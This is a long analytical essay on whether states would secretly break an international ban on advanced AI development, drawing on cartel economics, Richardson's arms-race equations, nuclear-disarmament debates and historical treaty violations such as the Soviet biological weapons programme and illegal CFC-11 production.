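Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical had an agreement with German bromine producers that reserved certain markets for them. Once it was clear that the war had stopped the Germans from exporting, Dow started selling in those markets. Levenstein and Suslow point out that the Germans could no longer punish Dow for this. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein found from the cartel's records that the ability to design rewards and punishments had been important to the cartel's success.

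A decisive lead would remove the threat of punishment in the same way, except that the cheating itself would bring this about. Let a state receive b a year under the ban and v a year, for ever, once it has a decisive lead. Suppose v is larger than b even after allowing for the chance that the project ends in catastrophe. The project takes w years and costs k a year. If nobody finds it in time, the state's gain from cheating is

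[δ^w × (v − b) − k × (1 − δ^w)]/(1 − δ).

The total cost of the project is at most kw, however patient the state is. The benefit, δ^w × (v − b)/(1 − δ), grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A sufficiently patient state will therefore cheat if it is sure of escaping detection.

Suppose the ban is worth 0.6 a year, sole control is worth 1 a year, and the project takes three years and costs 0.6 a year. Cheating is then the better choice when δ³ is above 0.6, or when the discount factor δ is above about 0.84. A government that values next year at 80% of this year complies, while one that values it at 90% cheats. The more patient government is therefore the one that cheats, whereas in the five-firm cartel the impatient firms cheated.

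Those who comply could also fare worse under an AI ban than in a cartel. In the five-firm example, a loyal member earns 0.03 while one other firm cheats, slightly more than the 0.028 it would earn if everyone competed, and it can retaliate in the next period. States that kept to a ban while a rival gained a decisive lead might have nothing left and no way to retaliate.

Compliance then depends on detecting the project before it succeeds. If timely detection leads to a permanent open race and the project's costs are negligible, the minimum chance of detection needed to deter a defector is again (T − C)/(T − R), where the payoffs are yearly values. The defector's patience does not change this minimum, because the rewards of success and the penalty for detection both lie in the future.

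A known end date weakens the threat of punishment in a pause, even if cheating can't produce a decisive lead. If the five firms knew that their cartel would end after ten periods, each would cheat in the tenth, since no punishment could follow. Because they would all cheat in the tenth anyway, they would have nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In an AI pause, however, a late start also reduces the incentive to cheat, because it leaves a state little time to get ahead before everyone else resumes.

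The cartel comparison therefore holds better the sooner rivals would catch up. Suppose a secret project gave a state sole control, worth 1 a year, until its rivals caught up and began an open race worth 0.2 a year. If the ban were worth 0.6 a year, a state with a discount factor of 0.95 would comply as long as the lead would last less than about 13 years, even if it were certain to get the lead. A government that expected its rivals to copy or steal its methods within five years would have reason to comply, as a patient cartel member does.

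The cartel model fits smaller violations even better. A state that trains a model slightly above the limit gains an advantage that the other states can match, and it still needs their cooperation afterwards. The other states could also respond with tariffs or sanctions, which need not restart an AI race. Cartels seem to have made little use of threats to punish cheating outside the market where it occurred. Igami and Sugaya found no sign that the vitamin producers planned to punish cheating on one vitamin by competing on another, although many of the firms sold several.

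## How does the incentive differ from that in an arms race?

In an arms race, each state builds because the other does, so restraint by one should reduce the other's incentive to build. A secret AI project that began after everyone else had stopped would have no rival to react to. Its incentive would be more like that of a firm that cheats on a cartel because its rivals are holding back. Nuclear disarmament is a closer comparison than an arms race, and strategists have argued for decades about what a few hidden bombs would be worth in a world with no others.

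### Building because the other side builds

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, described arms races with two equations. If x and y are the arms of two states, then each year

- change in x = ky − ax + g
- change in y = lx − by + h.

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to its rival's arms, and a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a state arm even if nobody threatened it.

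Suppose k and l are 0.4, a and b are 0.5, and g and h are 10. If two states start with 50 units of arms each, each state adds 20 because of its rival's arms, gives up 25 because of the cost and adds 10 because of its grievances, so it ends the year with 55. Each state's arms then rise by smaller steps each year and level off at 100. If k and l were 0.6, each state's arms would go from 50 to 65 to 81.5 and never level off.

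If one state in the milder race openly gives up all its arms once both have reached 100, the other's arms fall to 60 in the first year and 40 in the second, and settle near 20. Four fifths of the second state's arsenal was a response to its rival, and the rest came from its own grievances.

Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. They contain no payoffs, so a state that follows them does not consider that a disarmed rival would be easy to beat. The ratio formula for contests, in which a state's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, accounts for this. If the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1, a state's best choice against each level of effort by its rival is as follows.

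| Rival's effort | State's best effort | Chance of winning | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |

When the rival cuts its effort from 25 to 1, the state cuts its own from 25 to 9, much as Richardson's equations suggest, but its gain from racing more than triples. To anyone counting weapons, the race would appear to be winding down even though the reward for racing had gone up. The smaller effort would also be easier to hide. If the rival stopped altogether, the reward for racing would approach 100. If the two states would share the prize when neither raced, the gain from racing over complying would drop to about 50, because complying would then be worth 50 instead of nothing.

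### The security dilemma

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. What one state does to protect itself usually makes others less safe. They respond, and all end up poorer and no more secure. Jervis called this the security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues expect an intense version of it if governments believe the first superintelligence could let its owner take over the world.

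The dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then build fortifications without alarming anyone. It is most severe when attacking is easier and the weapons for both look the same. A technology that gave its owner a decisive lead would favour attack almost by definition. It is less clear whether others could tell what a project was for. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy, which would make a ban easier to verify. But a state might use the same model to find flaws in its own networks that it should repair and flaws in a rival's that it could exploit.

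A government that races only out of fear would stop if it had proof that its rival had stopped. The same proof would give a covert defector that wants a decisive lead more reason to continue, because a rival that has stopped is easier to outpace.

An open arms race limits what any participant can gain. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who advised President Eisenhower and later President Kennedy on science, described this in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960). He had helped to strengthen American defences for about 15 years and had seen the Soviet Union match each advance. He thought each country was in effect running an arms race with itself, because neither would lag behind for long on any new weapon.

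### Fifty hidden warheads

Suppose two states agree to keep the same number of nuclear warheads, but one secretly keeps 50 more. To see how much the extra 50 help, assume that every declared warhead sits in its own silo and that the cheating state fires all its warheads, spread evenly across the other state's silos. Each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

| Declared warheads on each side | Cheat's total | Victim's survivors if nothing was hidden | Victim's survivors with 50 hidden |
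|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,550 | 750 | about 738 |
| 100 | 150 | 50 | about 38 |
| 0 | 50 | – | none |

If each side has declared 1,500 warheads, a cheat's 50 hidden ones destroy about 12 extra silos and leave the victim more than 700 warheads to retaliate with. At 100 each, they reduce the retaliation by a quarter, though the remaining 38 warheads could still wreck the cheat's largest cities. If both sides have declared none, the victim can't retaliate, and the state with 50 can dictate terms. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, written when the world had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, rejects total disarmament partly because it would give anyone with hidden weapons an extraordinary advantage over everybody else.

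In 1960, inspectors could not have ruled out a hidden stock of that size. Wiesner reported that physical methods of estimating past production left an uncertainty of between 50 and 500 large weapons. He hoped that further study, and interviews with the people involved, would reduce that uncertainty. He also argued that an agreement outlawing missiles completely would need more assurance about small hidden forces than one that left each side with a large legal force.

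His solution was to let both sides keep a small, well-protected force and to shrink it as inspections improved. In his example, each side has 200 missiles in concrete emplacements. An attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to 10, and inspectors would notice a build-up that large with little searching. He warned that such figures depend heavily on missile accuracy. Under the table's simpler assumptions, a state that wanted 50 warheads to survive an attack would need 100 if it was sure the other side had hidden none. It would need 125 if the other side might have hidden 50, and 300 if the other side might have hidden 500.

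The same reasoning supports letting legal AI advance, as in Plan A, because a full halt would resemble the bottom row of the table. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a hundred warheads can deter a state that has 1,500 if enough of them would survive to do unbearable damage, while a legal AI somewhat weaker than a hidden one might offer much less protection.

Experience with verifying nuclear agreements is encouraging mainly for agreements that can tolerate some error. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those that states managed with nuclear weapons. But the superpowers' treaties left each side with thousands of warheads, so a few missed ones would have changed little. Inspectors of an AI ban might have to find every project above a modest size.

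### Would a world without nuclear weapons be stable?

In a 2007 newspaper article, the American elder statesmen Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz revived the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons, and President Obama endorsed the goal two years later. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had helped develop the theory of deterrence, was not persuaded. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that hardly anyone had asked why such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

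Abolishing nuclear weapons would leave the knowledge and much of the material in place. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. He believed a responsible government would make sure it had such material for a crisis, and would have to assume that others had done the same. The United States took about five years to build the first two bombs, but he thought a country that had already made bombs, such as India, might need only a few weeks.

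If a major war broke out or seemed near, every former nuclear power would rush to rebuild. In self-defence, the first to finish might bomb its enemy's laboratories and factories while demanding surrender, or threaten to bomb them unless its inspectors were allowed in to dismantle them. Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rebuilding ready for immediate use and to have already targeted their rivals' facilities. "It would be a nervous world," he wrote, in which every crisis was a nuclear crisis. He saw no reason to trade the existing world, which had gone more than 63 years without nuclear use, for such a world.

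The political scientist Charles Glaser had warned of a similar race to rearm in 1998, and Schelling had argued as early as 1962 that states would go on deterring one another even after total disarmament, through their ability to rearm. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell based his case for abolition on that ability. He accepted that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, but argued that this knowledge could deter cheating. If every former nuclear power could rebuild within weeks, a state would have little reason to cheat, because it could expect its victims to strike back before it had gained much from its monopoly.

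In *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, Ford (2010) examined this idea, which he calls countervailing reconstitution, as a way to make deeper nuclear cuts easier. His longer paper defines it as deliberately keeping the capacity to make nuclear weapons, so that at least some states could respond quickly if another state resumed production or someone discovered a hidden cache. He presumes that these would be the states that already have weapons, though not necessarily only those. Such a treaty would therefore probably preserve an inequality between states that are ready to rebuild and states that are not.

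Schell and Schelling agree on most of the facts. Schelling mentions that former nuclear powers might deter one another by making it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. They disagree about whether a short rebuilding time is calming or alarming. The answer depends largely on whether the ability to rebuild would survive an attack. Suppose a cheat has 50 hidden warheads, each with an even chance of destroying its target. If its rival's ability to rebuild depends on five known sites, the cheat can aim ten warheads at each and has a 99.5% chance of destroying all five. If the rival has 50 sites, the cheat has only one warhead for each, and about 25 survive. Concentrating capacity in a few places therefore invites the attack Schelling feared. Dispersing it widely comes closer to what Schell had in mind, but it also makes the sites harder to inspect.

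Another idea from 1960 would avoid a race to rebuild. Wiesner suggested keeping nuclear weapons in internationally supervised depots and returning them to their owners if any other nation turned out to have some. Western governments at the time wanted an international force instead, because they feared that a cheater could build a dangerous arsenal before others could react. Soviet officials thought inspectors would detect a large secret force in time. They also thought agreements could work only if the great powers preferred them to an arms race, in which case those powers would comply.

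In 2008, George Perkovich and James Acton examined what abolishing nuclear weapons would take in practice. In their study, reprinted with responses from other experts in the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, they considered whether the most sensitive civilian nuclear work is compatible with a world free of nuclear weapons and whether states should be allowed to withdraw from the agreement. They also considered an internationally controlled nuclear force and automatic punishments. In a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they argue that verification could never be perfect, and that even if it were, the world would still have to deter or defeat a state that chose to break the ban. Perkovich and Acton (2010) replied to their critics in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* that enforcement is harder and more important than verification.

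In a policy brief on verifying disarmament, Carlson writes that each state will need confidence that nobody has hidden a significant number of weapons, and that inspectors would notice any new production early enough for others to act. Each state will decide for itself how much confidence is enough. O'Hanlon (2012) wants an abolition treaty to contain clear rules on how the major powers might rearm after a violation, though he does not oppose abolition. No one has tried any of these designs yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that nobody can force the nuclear powers to disarm, and that their leaders think giving up the weapons unilaterally would destroy them politically.

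### Could a paused AI programme restart in time?

Under an AI ban, the counterpart of rebuilding is restarting AI development, which would take years if the parties had dismantled the chip industry. But companies that had kept serving customers during a pause could move their chips to research within days, and they would still have their best models from before the pause.

Gan's formulas suggest that a quick restart would be enough to counter a small secret project. Suppose two equal countries pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. One secretly resumes with 1% of the usual compute, and the other finds out after six months. If neither learns anything from the other and compute on both sides doubles every six months, the country that complied would pass the cheat about 17 days after restarting at full speed. If it needed two months to get back to full speed, it would pass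 the cheat about three weeks after that. As in Schell's argument, the cheat would hardly have time to use its lead.

A project large enough to match the rival's whole programme would be much more dangerous. In the table, a cheat starts six months before an equal rival, and then both work at full speed. In the warhead column, each side builds ten warheads a month. The AI column uses Gan's capability scale, which runs from 0, the level when the pause began, to 1, the level at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

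| Months since the cheat began | Cheat's lead in warheads | Cheat's lead in AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 60 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 60 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 60 | 0.48 |

The defector's lead in warheads stays at 60 and matters less every month, since its rival soon has enough to deter an attack. Its lead in AI capability almost quintuples, because better AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's model, the same compute yields progress ten times as fast at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom. By month 18, the defector has reached the top of the scale, 1, and its rival is just past halfway.

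The cheat's lead in time, however, shrinks from six months to 2.4. Its rival also reaches 1 in month 20.4, because it does its research when chips are more plentiful. If nobody's compute grew, the lag would remain six months. Software self-improvement therefore makes a head start larger without making it last longer, and the payoff depends on what the cheat could do in that time.

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap, because if progress were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own. The leading state would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. A state that cheated on nuclear disarmament would face no such weapons, but an AI ban would leave existing arsenals in place. Rendall and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much protection these arsenals would give. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find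 an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence led them, and others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. If Fearon is right, a lead of ten weeks would probably not be decisive, and even a lead of several years might not be.

Restarting an AI programme is also less certain to succeed than rebuilding a bomb. Engineers can expect a known weapon to work, but AI researchers would have to discover something that their rival may already have found. They would also start only after their government had judged the cheating serious enough. According to Gan, an American assessment of verification for the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having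 countermeasures ready in time. Fifty hidden warheads have a fairly predictable effect, but a hidden data centre might contain a model slightly better than the legal ones or one close to superintelligence, and inspectors outside the building could not tell which.

Wiesner was less worried about secret inventions because a new weapon has to be tested and then produced in quantity before it becomes a serious threat, and large-scale production is hard to hide. He also noted that the same technical ideas tend to appear in many places at about the same time, which may well be true of AI algorithms too. AI chips also have to be produced in quantity, but the owner of a trained model can copy it in minutes. A cheat might therefore go from a successful experiment to widespread use with almost no visible production.

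A covert defector could use an AI model without revealing that it existed. A hidden warhead gives its owner no influence until others learn about it, and revealing it sets off a race to rebuild arsenals. A hidden AI could do research, find flaws in foreign computer systems or advise on negotiations every day while the rest of the world believed the ban was working. It might even sabotage rivals' data centres before they knew they had to restart AI development. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country could enter a confrontation without its leaders knowing that secret cyberattacks had compromised it.

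A ban that depended on a fast restart could produce Schelling's nervous world. Governments would keep research teams and training plans ready, practise switching their chips from customers to research, and look for ways to disable the other side's data centres first. A false alarm could then start the race the ban was meant to prevent. Delays built into the restart would give governments time to check an alarm, but would also give a real cheat more time.

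### Four kinds of restraint compared

The table compares the four cases, assuming that the AI lead can become decisive. Visibility depends partly on whether there is something to count. Satellites can photograph missile silos and ships, and firms can at least see their own sales fall. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Even a covert defector might therefore not know how far ahead it was.

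| | Cartel | Arms race | Nuclear disarmament | AI ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What a rival's restraint does to the reward** | Raises it, because extra sales fetch a higher price | Raises what a secret builder could win, but removes the fear that makes most states build | Raises it most at the last step, when the first hidden weapons become a monopoly | Raises it by removing competitors, but does not make the technology any easier to build or control |
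| **Does the game continue after cheating?** | Yes, usually within weeks or months | Yes, as rivals match each advance | Yes, if others can rebuild before the cheat disarms them | Only if others act before the lead is decisive |
| **How others punish a cheat** | They cut prices or copy the violation | They build more themselves | They rearm, or attack the hidden arsenal | They restart, impose sanctions, or sabotage or attack the project |
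| **How visible the gain is** | Lost sales and lower prices show it, but may have innocent causes | Often high for large weapons, lower for research | Very low until the cheat reveals the weapons | Chips and electricity may show up, but the model's ability is hard to measure and its use can stay secret |

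## What happened when states or firms secretly broke bans that others kept?

States and firms have secretly broken bans that most others kept. These cases give some idea of whether compliance by others made cheating more rewarding, and whether anyone cheated for that reason. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest to what an AI ban might produce, because the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival, had already destroyed its own biological weapons.

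### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, banned developing, producing or keeping such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. In late 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

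The Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest of its kind in history, with 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. It had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them run by a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Scientists used genetic engineering to try to make germs that could resist antibiotics and get past vaccines. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents, and seven or eight reserve factories could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

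American compliance made the Soviet Union's biological weapons more useful. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how, after the United States gave up its programme, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and transferred or retired the people who understood germ warfare. This made the West easier to attack and the Soviet programme easier to hide. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) thinks the military case for the programme rested largely on surprise, since an enemy that did not know about the weapons could not defend against them. He also lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among six reasons the Soviets pursued it.

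The order of events fits this explanation, because the big Soviet expansion came only after the Americans had stopped. In 1967 a Soviet decree called for chemical and biological preparations in response to what officials saw as a successful American programme, as a state in an arms race would. By the end of the decade the Soviet programme was making little progress, and a scientist who later worked in it said the military had considered closing it.

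But other things had changed too. Western biologists were learning to move genes between organisms, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who had influence with Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly complained that the party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. Many of the weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought the target would be China, which had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. China did not join the convention until 1984, so American compliance would have mattered little to a plan against it.

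Many people in the programme also believed that the United States was cheating. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed this until he toured the old American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. American agencies had encouraged the belief by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing.

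Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee documents available to him never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. He adds that Soviet intelligence never found an American programme. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known from raw reports that the Americans had stopped, but may not have told the decision-makers.

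The KGB briefings are weak evidence of what the leaders believed, because whether the leaders were afraid or saw an opening, they would have wanted their scientists to hear the same story. In the two-state game's terms, a leader who knew the Americans had stopped was acting on T − C, the gain from racing against a complying rival. A scientist who believed the briefings was acting on R − S, the gain from joining a race already under way. The programme could draw on both motives. American compliance probably helped make the expansion attractive, but the programme dated from 1928 and had powerful supporters who would have wanted it to grow anyway.

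The West had an early warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Proof came only in 1989, when the programme had been breaking the treaty for 14 years. That year a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, revealed an effort ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated.

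If the Soviet program had employed 65,000 people throughout, they would have worked about 900,000 person-years before the first defection. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.1% chance of a defection in any year. A modern project would probably leak sooner, since few Soviet citizens could travel abroad and most of the staff knew only a small part of the program. Even so, the number of people who know a secret is a poor predictor of how long it will last.

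Discovery did not quickly end the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme did not give it a decisive lead. Alibek claimed that the Soviet military had prepared long-range missiles to carry germs, but Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads, and the bombers and bomblets that did exist could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, so a germ attack would have risked nuclear retaliation even if Americans had little defence against disease.

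### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. It destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned its production worldwide by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The amount in the air should then have fallen faster and faster as old foam leaked less of it.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in CFC-11 concentrations had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a northern source. In Hawaii,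 autumn air samples that were high in other industrial gases from eastern Asia had become high in CFC-11 too. Montzka and colleagues judged that leaks from old foam and demolished buildings would have had to increase implausibly fast to explain the rise.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, by combining wind models with measurements from nearby South Korea and Japan. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) put eastern China's share of the global rise at 60%, give or take 40 percentage points. Nobody knows where the rest came from, because few other regions have stations downwind that could detect such a source.

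Most of the gas stayed in the foam, so far more was produced than escaped. The United Nations Environment Programme's *CFC-11* estimates that undisclosed producers made between 320,000 and 700,000 tonnes from 2007 to 2019. The upper figure is nearly two years of world production at the late-1980s peak.

The cheats here were companies. China itself would count as a covert defector only if officials were complicit, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* mentions no official policy behind the cheating. The agency, a campaign group, obtained evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11, and traders told it that most of the industry used the gas because it was cheaper and made better foam. The agency's *Blowing It* calculates that use on the scale the companies described could explain most of the extra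 emissions.

CFC-11 typically cost about $150 a tonne less than the legal alternative, according to Plastics Today's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. UNEP estimates undisclosed production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. If each tonne replaced a tonne of the legal chemical, the whole industry saved only about $6 million to $10.5 million a year.

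The ban had therefore not made CFC-11 scarce and expensive in China, though one might expect it to have done so if compliance elsewhere had driven the cheating. Scarcity of the substitute may have mattered more. Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* reports the campaigners' estimate that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms could have switched to CFC-11 after supplies of HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, fell. The dates give this some support. The same protocol required developing countries to freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013, and UNEP estimates that illegal CFC-11 production rose that year from at most 40,000 tonnes a year to at least that much. But UNEP thinks the production began around 2007, so low cost must have been enough to attract some firms before the freeze.

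A foam maker gains most from cheating when its competitors pay for the legal chemical, but in this industry many did not. One seller estimated that CFC-11 had 70% of the Chinese market, and 18 of the 25 companies the campaigners contacted were using it. Neither figure comes from a representative sample, but if they are roughly right, an honest firm risked losing customers to cheaper rivals. Compliance was nearly universal among governments but poor among competing firms, and a firm's temptation to cheat depended mainly on what its competitors did.

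The European market for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later group of refrigerants, is a better example of compliance raising the reward for cheating. The European Union began cutting the legal supply in 2015. As it approached a 37% cut in 2018, prices peaked at 6 to 13 times their original level and smuggling surged, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal trade in refrigerants*. The more closely legal suppliers kept to their quotas, the more a smuggler could charge.

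The CFC-11 case ended quickly once it was public. China stepped up enforcement, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to 5,000 tonnes a year, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). Chipperfield and colleagues expect the extra gas to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally. No firm gained a lasting lead, because any competitor could buy the same chemical. Monitoring stations detected the CFC-11 emissions, but an AI ban would have no equivalent because chips don't release a gas that would reveal their use.

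### Overweight cruisers and an open exit

The naval treaties between the world wars had no inspectors. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and allowed Japan three fifths of the tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. It also capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each. The London treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers and Japan 12.

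Several navies went over the limits. Italy's Zara-class cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons, and some of Japan's heavy cruisers exceeded the cap by 10% or more. Some of the excess was deliberate, and some arose because designers tried to fit too many guns and too much armour into a legal hull and underestimated the weight. Britain got a good look at one of the Italian ships, the *Gorizia*, when it stopped at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, after almost five years in service.

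Cheating on this scale could not have won a war. If all 12 Japanese heavy cruisers had been 15% over the weight limit, and fighting strength had been proportional to weight, they would have been equivalent to 13.8 legal ships. That would have raised Japan's strength from 67% of the American heavy cruiser force to 77%. Japan could also narrow the gap legally, because the United States spent much of this period building fewer ships than the treaties allowed.

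Japan made its real bid for naval superiority by leaving the Washington treaty. Many of its naval officers resented the treaty's lower ratio for Japan, as a lagging country might resent an AI ban that froze its position, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would withdraw. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the old limit had been 35,000. The navy hid the ship behind screens. It chose 18-inch guns partly because American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal, which would make it hard for them to carry guns that large.

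Japan's secrecy about the *Yamato* was of limited use because its rivals had been on guard since it left the treaty. When Japan refused to say what it was building, the United States, Britain and France raised their limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, without knowing how large the ship was. In 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American fleet. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, just as aircraft carriers were replacing battleships as the most important warships. A covert defector would have stayed in the treaty and kept its rivals at 35,000 tons, but hiding the ship for the four years it took to build would have been difficult.

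### North Korea's bomb

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted full inspections only in 1992. Within months, tests by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors suggested that it had separated plutonium more times than it had declared, probably starting in 1989. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site but instead made a deal in 1994 that froze the plutonium work. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. By the mid-2020s, outside experts thought it had around 50.

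Inspectors found good evidence that North Korea was cheating 14 years before its first nuclear test, but this did not stop it from building a bomb. The other parties had little left to threaten it with. North Korea was already poor and isolated, it had artillery within range of Seoul, and China did not want its government to collapse. The case supports the worry that a covert defector might survive discovery if others thought acting against it was more dangerous than leaving it alone.

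North Korea's bomb was more valuable because of its neighbours' restraint. South Korea had given up a secret weapons project in the 1970s under American pressure, and Japan never built a bomb, so North Korea became the only one of the three with nuclear weapons. But if the other two had been armed, it would have had more to fear and probably more reason to build. Its government has always presented the weapons as protection against the United States, which has thousands and is allowed them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the fall of Libya's Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 as proof that it was right. No open archive shows whether its leaders also saw an advantage in their neighbours' restraint. The weapons gave them a good chance of keeping power, and neither South Korea nor Japan has felt compelled to build a bomb in response, largely because the United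 States protects both.

### States that held back

A list of violations makes cheating look more common than it is. About 185 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In more than fifty years, the IAEA's board has formally found only six of them, about 3%, in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Most of the others had little temptation to resist, because they had neither the means nor any strong wish to build a bomb, but Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built one and didn't.

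South Africa made six nuclear bombs in the late 1970s and the 1980s. It had not yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not promised to abstain. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to take the bombs apart. The country joined the treaty in July 1991, and in March 1993 de Klerk told the public that the bombs had existed.

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons even though no other African state had any. The bombs had lost most of their purpose because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. The payoff from staying armed had therefore fallen, while the payoff from complying had risen. Some critics also suspect that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to the majority government that would follow it.

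The same South African government ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but began a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in 1981. A country's restraint under one treaty is therefore a poor reason to trust it under another.

Outside pressure explains some of the other cases. In January 1988 the deputy director of a Taiwanese nuclear institute fled to the United States with evidence of a secret weapons programme. Washington made Taiwan shut it down, which it could do because Taiwan depended on American protection. Neither the United States nor China has a protector that could make it stop a secret AI programme.

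### Would anyone have found out in time?

In Gan's model of a pause, a country that cheats at the start needs 12 months to pass the leader, and inspectors must have at least a 32% chance of finding its project within that time. The table applies that test to the four historical cases. It shows the chance of discovery in the first 12 months for each case, assuming that the actual delay before discovery was the average.

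| Case | Delay before strong evidence emerged | Chance of discovery within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (1975 to 1989) | 14 years | 7% |
| CFC-11 (2010 to 2018) | 8 years | 12% |
| The cruiser *Gorizia* (1931 to 1936) | 5 years | 18% |
| North Korea's plutonium (1989 to 1992) | 3 years | 28% |

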